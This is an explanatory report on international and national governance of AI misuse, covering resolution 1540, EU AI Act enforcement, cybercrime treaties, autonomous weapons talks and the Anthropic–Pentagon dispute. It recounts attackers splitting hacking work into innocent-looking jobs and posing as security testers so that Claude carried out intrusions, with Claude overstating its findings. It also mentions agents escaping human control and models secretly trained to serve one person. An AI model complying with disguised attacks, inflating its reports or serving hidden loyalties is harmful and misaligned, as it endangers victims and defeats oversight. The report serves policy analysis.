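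1. Under Article 39, it determines that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
2. It then decides on measures. Article 41 covers those without armed force, such as trade sanctions or cutting off communications, and Article 42 allows military action.

The Security Council has 15 members. A binding decision needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. If it passes, it binds even states that voted against it or had no seat on the Council. Article 103 also gives duties under the Charter priority over those in other treaties.

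The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Security Council has read the phrase broadly. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat. A wave of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals in several countries could therefore qualify, though a single attack probably would not. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the Council has yet to work out how Article 39 applies to AI. It also finds that the Council lacks regular access to technical expertise and struggles to attribute responsibility when AI is involved.

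### The precedent of resolution 1540

The Council usually acts against a particular country or group. In resolution 1540 it did something closer to passing a law for the whole world. Early in 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted to having sold nuclear technology abroad through a private network. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were mainly about what governments did, and dealers like Khan had exploited the gap. On 28 April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540 under Chapter VII, with three main duties for every state:

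- It must not support non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- It must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use these weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does.
- It must control the relevant materials and technology at home, through accounting, physical security, border checks and export controls.

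Suppose a technician steals a dangerous virus from a vaccine laboratory and sells it to a cult abroad. The laboratory's government should have had storage rules for the virus and border checks, and it should be able to prosecute the technician. The cult's government should be able to prosecute the buyers. The Council sets the rule, while national authorities have jurisdiction over the people involved and must detect violations, identify who is responsible and punish them. This arrangement can meet the enforcement test as long as the national authorities do their part.

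The Council has limited means of making states comply. A committee of its members reviews reports from governments and arranges help for those that lack money or expertise. More than 180 states have submitted at least one report, a high figure for the UN, but the reports are better evidence of which laws a country has than of whether anyone enforces them. The committee has no inspectors, and the Council would have to vote again to penalize a state that ignores its duties.

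Some governments also disliked how the Council made the rules. Pakistan, then a Council member, argued that the Council should not legislate for states that had taken no part in the negotiations, though it voted for the resolution. An AI resolution would face the same objection, with more justification, because the whole world uses AI and few countries have a say in how companies build it.

### What a version for AI would contain

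Resolution 1540 already covers one kind of AI misuse. The laws it requires governments to pass prohibit certain weapons regardless of the tools used to develop them, so a cult that designs a nerve agent with a chatbot's help is breaking those laws. But the resolution does not clearly require governments to make the chatbot's developer do anything, and it does not cover an attack on a hospital's computers.

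A version for AI would have to fill both gaps. It would first name the forbidden uses, such as disabling hospitals or power grids and helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and require every state to make them crimes. As the counterpart to guarding a virus, governments would have to make companies that develop or host dangerous models verify their customers' identities, watch for signs of an attack, keep records for investigators and protect model weights from thieves. Each state would also need to name a contact point that could warn a victim abroad and pass on evidence quickly. Neither the summit texts nor the Council of Europe's convention provides for this. A committee with technical staff would review progress and help poorer countries.

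Defining the controlled item would be the hardest part. In 2004 governments could draw on existing lists of dangerous chemicals, pathogens and equipment. They have no agreed list of dangerous models. The Seoul ministers' plan for shared risk thresholds might have led to one, but it produced no agreement in Paris or New Delhi. A list would also soon be out of date. Open model weights are harder to track than vials in a laboratory because anyone can copy them, so controls on the original developer would not affect copies already in circulation.

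### Why a veto is likely

The 2004 resolution was easy for the five permanent members to accept because it restrained private dealers without limiting their own nuclear arsenals. A similar resolution on AI would apply to companies that the United States and China regard as national assets. The United States opposed even the appointment of scientists to a panel that can only give advice, so it seems unlikely to let a UN committee examine how American companies monitor their customers. China voted for the panel but might well object to outside scrutiny of its own developers. Russia, Britain and France could each worry that the resolution's definitions would cover their intelligence services.

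The Center on International Cooperation reports that the Security Council's permanent members do not agree enough to create even a new subsidiary body or agenda item on AI. It therefore recommends that the Council work through what it already has, by holding regular briefings on AI, giving AI more attention in its work on particular countries, and using expert groups to look for violations that involve technology.

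A veto is not certain. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's point is that rival powers share an interest in stopping criminals, and this applies to all five permanent members. A resolution that covered only non-state actors and left the checking to national authorities would have the best chance of passing. A serious attack might also change minds, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. Within three weeks, the Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism.

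### Where such a resolution could reach

A resolution like this would suit the criminal case, the gang's attack on hospitals abroad. The company's government would have to make the company watch for the gang and keep records, and the gang's government would have to treat the attack as a crime. If that government sheltered the gang, the Council could threaten sanctions, but these would need another vote, which could also be vetoed. If the gang ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the resolution would achieve little, though the police would still have a crime to investigate and a duty to cooperate.

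The resolution would not cover the surveillance case, because the user there is a government. The Security Council could still act under Chapter VII, because the Charter's protection of a state's domestic affairs makes an exception for Chapter VII measures. The Council imposed an arms embargo on Libya in 2011 after its government attacked protesters. But that embargo followed open killing, and the Council's fifteen member governments, several of which run large surveillance programmes themselves, are very unlikely to call secretly reading messages a threat to the peace.

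A Security Council resolution on AI could make surveillance easier. If every state has to make AI companies identify their users and keep records of what they ask, a repressive government could use those records to find people who have asked about protests. It could also define criticism of the government as an AI crime and claim to be carrying out the Council's orders. Human rights groups made a similar complaint about the counter-terrorism laws that governments passed after 2001. The drafters could reduce the danger by defining the crimes narrowly and requiring a court order for access to records, but the Council would have to rely on the same government's courts to apply these safeguards.

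A resolution modelled on 1540 would also not cover the weapons case, because a state laboratory works under its government's authority. The Council would have to act against the country directly, as it has before. In 1991, after the Gulf War, it ordered Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors, who gradually uncovered a programme Iraq had hidden. Few governments would submit to the same terms unless they had just lost a war, as Iraq had. The Council has also imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006 for its nuclear weapons, and North Korea has kept building them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. The sanctions stayed in force, but with fewer people checking whether they were obeyed.

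## Who can stop a misuse of AI today?

The Security Council could order every state to act against AI misuse, but it has not yet done so. The company that hosts a model usually has the first chance to stop its misuse. The best-documented example is a 2025 espionage campaign, and one company did almost all the work of stopping it.

### The spies who used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that some of its customers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to GTG-1002, its label for a group working for the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

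The operators chose the targets, and their software divided each attack into small technical jobs for Claude, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. However, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

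The campaign went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, decided who was to blame, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations "as appropriate" and shared what it had learned with the authorities. The bans ended the group's use of those accounts, but not any access it had already gained to victims' networks. Anthropic found signs that the operators had handed their access to other teams for longer-term spying, and only the victims could remove those teams.

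Some outside experts doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations use to check whether the same attacker has broken into their systems. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

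Beaumont is right that Anthropic's report contains no such traces. It also does not explain how the company linked the group to China. Tentler is partly right, since Anthropic itself says that Claude exaggerated its findings and that the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools. LeCun's accusation concerns Anthropic's motives, but the company's story could be true even if it has a commercial interest in telling it. Nobody outside Anthropic could settle these disputes without its records, and no international body had the power to demand them.

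No international body is known to have investigated the campaign or checked the attribution. The most visible official response came from the US House Homeland Security Committee, which asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify.

### What companies can see

A company that hosts a model can set rules for its customers, inspect their requests, block some answers and close accounts. It can also restrict access to its most capable model, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. These controls are the quickest because the company does not need a court order or another country's permission.

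Classifiers work before any harm occurs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request that gets slightly past the filter should still be fairly safe. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so it also refused more programmers with innocent questions.

Each company sees only part of what an attacker does. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on GTG-1002 that it could see only the group's use of Claude. If a gang uses one company's model to look for weaknesses and another's to write ransom notes, each company may have too little evidence to recognise the attack. Companies could pool their evidence, but their Seoul commitments do not require them to warn one another or the victims. Companies also see nothing when someone runs a model on private hardware.

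The number of known cases is growing, though this could partly reflect better detection. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers more than 30 groups that the company tracks under labels like GTG-1002. Readers cannot learn from such reports how many groups a company has missed.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company by letter to cut off access to them for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the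 letter.

Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that it did so late that same night. The episode exposed a broader weakness in company controls, because a company that cannot tell which country its customers are from will often struggle to identify them to the police.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said it then tested other models on the same flaws. It reported that many weaker models could find them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the order kept very little from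 foreign attackers that they could not get elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It revoked the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The public got Fable 5 back the next day. The result was "a fragile truce", according to a headline on *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

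The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had fairly often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but applying one to every foreigner in the world was new. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

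The order is the clearest evidence of who controls a hosted model. Within hours, a single government department with authority over one company stopped people all over the world from using two models. No UN body, summit or treaty can do anything similar.

The order was a poor way to stop misuse because it restricted people based on their nationality rather than what they were doing. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept his account while a German hospital's security team lost theirs. The government might reasonably reply that in an emergency it had no time to find out which users were dangerous, but that reply is less convincing because it never explained what the emergency was.

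Foreign governments had no formal say in the order, although it applied to their citizens, including British staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Anthropic's customers had no chance to object either. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that makes the process transparent and bases decisions on technical facts. Just Security reported speculation that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had already designated a supply chain risk in February. The government has not published a reason for the order, so nobody outside it can tell whether this is true.

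The US government can also get results without a formal order. It asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. When the dispute ended, Anthropic promised to give the US government more access to important new models before release and to report significant misuse quickly. Anthropic hopes these arrangements will become a template for global coordination, but for now other governments would have to ask for their own arrangements.

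### The European Union's powers

Unlike other international bodies, the European Union can pass laws that bind companies directly. Its member states gave it this power by treaty, so they do not each have to ratify a new law. The AI Act also covers companies based elsewhere if they offer their models in the EU, so an American developer can avoid it only by staying out of the European market.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It acts through its AI Office. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) lists its main powers as demanding documents, getting access to a model for testing, ordering a developer to reduce a risk, and imposing fines. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market. Under Article 101 of the Act, the maximum fine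 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The duties on developers are separate from the Act's bans on particular uses of AI, which appear in Article 5:

| | Duties on model developers | Article 5 bans |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that provide general-purpose models | Those who supply or use a banned AI system |
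| Example | Reduce the risk that a very advanced model helps with cyberattacks | Do not use AI to recognise employees' emotions at work, with limited exceptions |
| Applied from | 2 August 2025 | 2 February 2025, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Who enforces | The Commission, since 2 August 2026 | Mostly national authorities |
| Maximum fine for a company | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €35 million or 7% of turnover |

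The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among those harms. This covers a good deal of misuse, but the duty falls on the developer. Someone who uses a model to hack a hospital breaks criminal law, but the AI Act adds no penalty.

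Article 5 does apply to users, but it bans only a short list of practices, such as manipulative techniques, social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The newest bans, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the same day, the Commission used a different law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps.

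National authorities handle most breaches of Article 5. According to the European Commission, the AI Office takes over when the same company provides both the banned system and its underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The EU's data protection supervisor handles breaches by the EU's own institutions.

The AI Office started using its new powers within a month of getting them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that date fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, discussed the requests on LinkedIn. Some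 leading developers had to explain how they secure their models, use outside testers and monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data.

On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins by AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, The Next Web, 2026). The Next Web had not verified the Euronews report.

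The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible. This suggests that the inquiry Euronews described was at an early stage.

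Later in November, several civil society groups and researchers asked EU leaders to make sure the Commission used all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. In their open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they also complained that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The AI Office has limited resources to check these declarations. Before its full powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

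The November questions are about agents that escaped human control, so they do not show how the Commission would handle misuse. Its legal authority may be stronger there. Lawyers told The Next Web that the Act's research exemption covers a company's internal testing, but a criminal gang would normally use a model already on the market. The Commission could ask why the company failed to notice the gang, test the model's safeguards and order improvements.

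That process would probably be too slow to save the first hospital, though it might protect later ones. Under a regulation in force since 10 August, companies can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These protections are reasonable for a company facing an enormous fine, but they take time.

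The Commission's power is also mostly a power to prohibit. It can keep a model out of Europe, but it could not have made Washington restore Europeans' access in June.

### Catching the gang

National police and prosecutors still have to arrest hackers, because neither companies nor the Commission can. They can often use ordinary criminal law. In October 2024, for example, a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended prison sentence for making malicious software with the help of generative AI. He lived in Japan, where the police could arrest him, so the case was much easier than one in which the victim, the company and the gang are in three different countries.

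The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001, requires its parties to make it a crime to break into a computer system or seriously disrupt one. This applies whether or not the attacker used AI. The treaty has been in force since 2004 and has about 80 parties, including the United States, Japan and most EU countries. Russia, China and India have not joined.

Suppose that a gang in Romania uses an American company's model to attack a hospital in Germany. All three countries are parties to the convention, so the investigation could run as follows:

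1. The German police contact their American counterparts through a network that is open day and night, and ask them to preserve the gang's account records.
2. The American authorities have the company keep the records for at least 60 days while Germany prepares a formal request.
3. Once they grant the request, Germany receives the evidence, which might include the gang's prompts, payment details and internet addresses.
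4. The evidence leads to Romania, whose police arrest the suspects. Romania can extradite them to Germany. If it refuses because they are Romanian citizens, it must put the case to its own prosecutors if Germany asks.

The convention is much more concrete than the AI treaties and declarations. It supplies a rule, jurisdiction, help with attribution and a real sanction. It does not provide for detection, because it does not require an AI company to notice the gang or warn the hospital.

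Records may also be deleted before investigators can get them, because formal requests for evidence often take months. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring that customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards, and it said the change had real downsides with customers. If a hospital finds the intruders after six weeks and the company hadn't flagged the account, the prompts could already be gone. Keeping data longer would help the police, but it would also create a larger store of private conversations that thieves and governments would want.

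The convention helps much less when suspects live in a country that will not cooperate. In February 2024, police from about ten countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, a ransomware gang whose software criminals had used against hospitals, and made arrests in Poland and Ukraine. The United States later charged a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as the gang's leader. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so Khoroshev has faced few consequences beyond sanctions and the loss of his anonymity.

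The UN Convention against Cybercrime could extend cooperation to more countries. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and around 70 states signed it after it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The signatories include Russia, China, the EU and the United Kingdom. The convention is not yet in force and will take effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. The UN's convention on organised crime, which also needed 40 ratifications, took almost three years to enter into force.

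Much of the new treaty resembles the Budapest Convention, including the crimes it covers and the emergency contact network. In the criminal case, the new treaty would mainly add a legal channel between countries that have none. Some of the countries most likely to shelter the gang are not parties to the Budapest Convention. Police in Vietnam, which is not a party either, could use the new treaty to ask for evidence or an arrest in Russia if both countries ratified it. But the United States, which probably holds the most useful evidence, did not sign in Hanoi, so the police could not use the treaty to get records from an American AI company.

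The UN convention also lets governments request electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups and technology companies, including Microsoft, objected that some governments punish criticism that severely. A state can refuse a request if it has good reason to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, but it doesn't have to.

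Neither treaty is likely to reach the people behind GTG-1002, if Anthropic was right about who they were. China has signed the UN convention, but a state may refuse a request that it thinks would harm its security, and no government is likely to hand over its own spies.

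## What happens when the misuser is a government?

Police cooperation and fines work against criminals and companies when a government wants to use them. In the surveillance and weapons cases, the user is itself a government, which is unlikely to turn these tools on its own agencies. Other governments could object, but they have mostly exempted security agencies and armed forces from their own AI rules.

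### The exemption for national security

The Council of Europe's AI convention lets governments exempt national security activities and excludes national defence altogether. The EU's AI Act is much stricter towards companies, but it has a similar gap. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved, so the exemption extends to private contractors. If an intelligence agency hires a company to build a system that scores citizens for disloyalty, and uses it only for national security, the Act's ban on social scoring does not apply.

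The word "exclusively" limits the exemption somewhat. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, the Act still covers systems with both civil and security uses, as well as security systems that police later use for ordinary law enforcement. The EU could not have narrowed the exemption much further, because its founding treaty makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State".

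The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue also exclude military AI. Berliner Zeitung, citing a preview of the meeting, reported that the Bridgetown summit on AI safety in November 2026 left it out too.

Governments have real reasons for these exemptions. A public description of how an agency's model looks for spies would help spies avoid it, and a country that accepted limits might face an enemy that had not. Many governments would probably refuse to join a treaty without them. But a government that wants to watch its critics can give the same reasons, and outsiders rarely see enough to tell whether those reasons are sincere.

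### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, is one of the few treaties under which governments discuss military AI directly. For more than a decade its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates such a weapon may not know exactly whom it will hit, or when and where. Not all of these weapons use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous in this sense because a remote pilot chooses the target.

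The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The CCW talks concern whether to add specific bans and restrictions. From 2023, a group of government experts worked on the elements of an agreement. A 2025 draft, for example, would have states limit the types of target a weapon could attack and the time and area in which it could operate. The experts reached consensus on a set of elements before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, but did not decide whether an agreement would be legally binding.

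That conference lasted five days and ended in Geneva in the early hours of 21 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and that around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week.

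The members settled on another two years of work. The conference president said the experts will "develop" an agreement because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). By 2028 the experts can also recommend whether the agreement should become a binding protocol, which would be added to the treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, said the conference had missed an opportunity.

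Nakamitsu has a point, since the experts' job has grown from listing elements to producing an agreement. But the countries that blocked binding rules in 2026 can block them again in 2028. Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. Three days after the conference, he told the Security Council that negotiations should start urgently, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

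Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it in another forum. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an agreement, though not all 163 necessarily want a binding one. Governments that were disappointed with the CCW's rules on landmines negotiated a complete ban outside it in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Countries that want rules on autonomous weapons may have to choose between a weak agreement that includes the main military powers and a strong one that doesn't.

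Even a binding protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would cover only weapons, so it would not stop a government from reading its citizens' messages. It would also need a way to check compliance, because the CCW has no inspectors.

### The military AI summits lose support

Governments have also held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), an initiative of the Netherlands and South Korea. Each produced a declaration with no legal force. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the three.

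| Summit | States that endorsed the declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed, according to RSIS |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Counts of signatories to the 2026 text vary because governments could sign after the summit. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed at the summit, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS counted 40 a few weeks later, and the Spanish foreign ministry's official list for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. The list includes Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons. Dawn also reports that China stayed out of the 2023 text, which contradicts RSIS.

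The 2026 declaration contains 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Governments should share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", so even this unenforceable promise has the usual exemption. The declaration also omits an expert commission's proposal for a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS found this unsurprising, because every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear risk.

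RSIS blames part of the decline on the summit's delay and on worsening US relations with both China and Europe. It argues that middle powers can keep REAIM going without the United States and China. The middle powers could agree on good practice among themselves, but the two governments with the most advanced AI would be under no pressure to follow it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the most concrete attempt to limit a government's use of an obedient model came from the company that supplied the model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute developed.

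American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

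In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how a company could be both a likely saboteur and an essential supplier.

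Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The department formalised the designation on 3 March. The next morning, the department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's Dario Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "we are very close here".

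Anthropic made a different argument for each limit. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For instance, American agencies can already buy people's location records from data brokers, and have often done so without a warrant. A single record reveals little, but a model could combine millions of them to work out who attended a protest and whom they met afterwards. A promise to obey the law gives little protection against uses that lawmakers did not foresee. Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

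The Pentagon held that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces operate within the law. Michael said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, which would be a serious problem in a battle. He also said an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose.

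The democratic argument is strong. Nobody elected Anthropic, and another company could use the same leverage to impose conditions that most voters would hate. But the argument mainly supports the department's right to choose a different supplier, which Anthropic never contested, and does much less to justify punishing the company.

### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law behind that designation, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary".

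The department had made a second designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even if Anthropic had good intentions. It wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

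On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading could expose every government contractor to the same treatment (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

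### Who set the limit, and who could remove it?

The two courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Judge Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or alter a model after delivering it. The appeals court's majority wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

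The descriptions are compatible because they apply at different times. Anthropic decides during training what a model will refuse, but loses control once it delivers the model. The department and its cloud providers then test each new model before approving it, so they have a chance to find unwanted refusals and reject the model.

The contract was the only limit on tasks that Claude would perform, and it gave Anthropic no way to detect violations. If an agency had used Claude Gov to search Americans' messages, Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone had told the company.

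Because Anthropic set the limit, the department could avoid it by changing supplier. Even Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, wrote that the department is "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the break, reportedly with a "safety layer" that Amodei called "safety theater" in a staff memo. A company's refusal will therefore limit a government only if its rivals also refuse or its model is much better than theirs. An act of Congress would be much harder for the department to avoid.

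No international institution was involved in this dispute. Anthropic's surveillance limit also protected only Americans, so it would not have helped a German whose messages an American agency wanted to read.

### Seizing power without many helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that obedient AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power. They start from the fact that rulers have always needed helpers. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and roughly twice as many informers. Helpers can refuse, as an elite KGB unit did in Moscow in August 1991 when the leaders of a coup wanted it to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and informers without ever refusing, a plotter needs fewer people to agree.

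Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally, including when he breaks the law.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve him covertly. The government might then install it throughout the armed forces, believing that it obeyed the normal chain of command.
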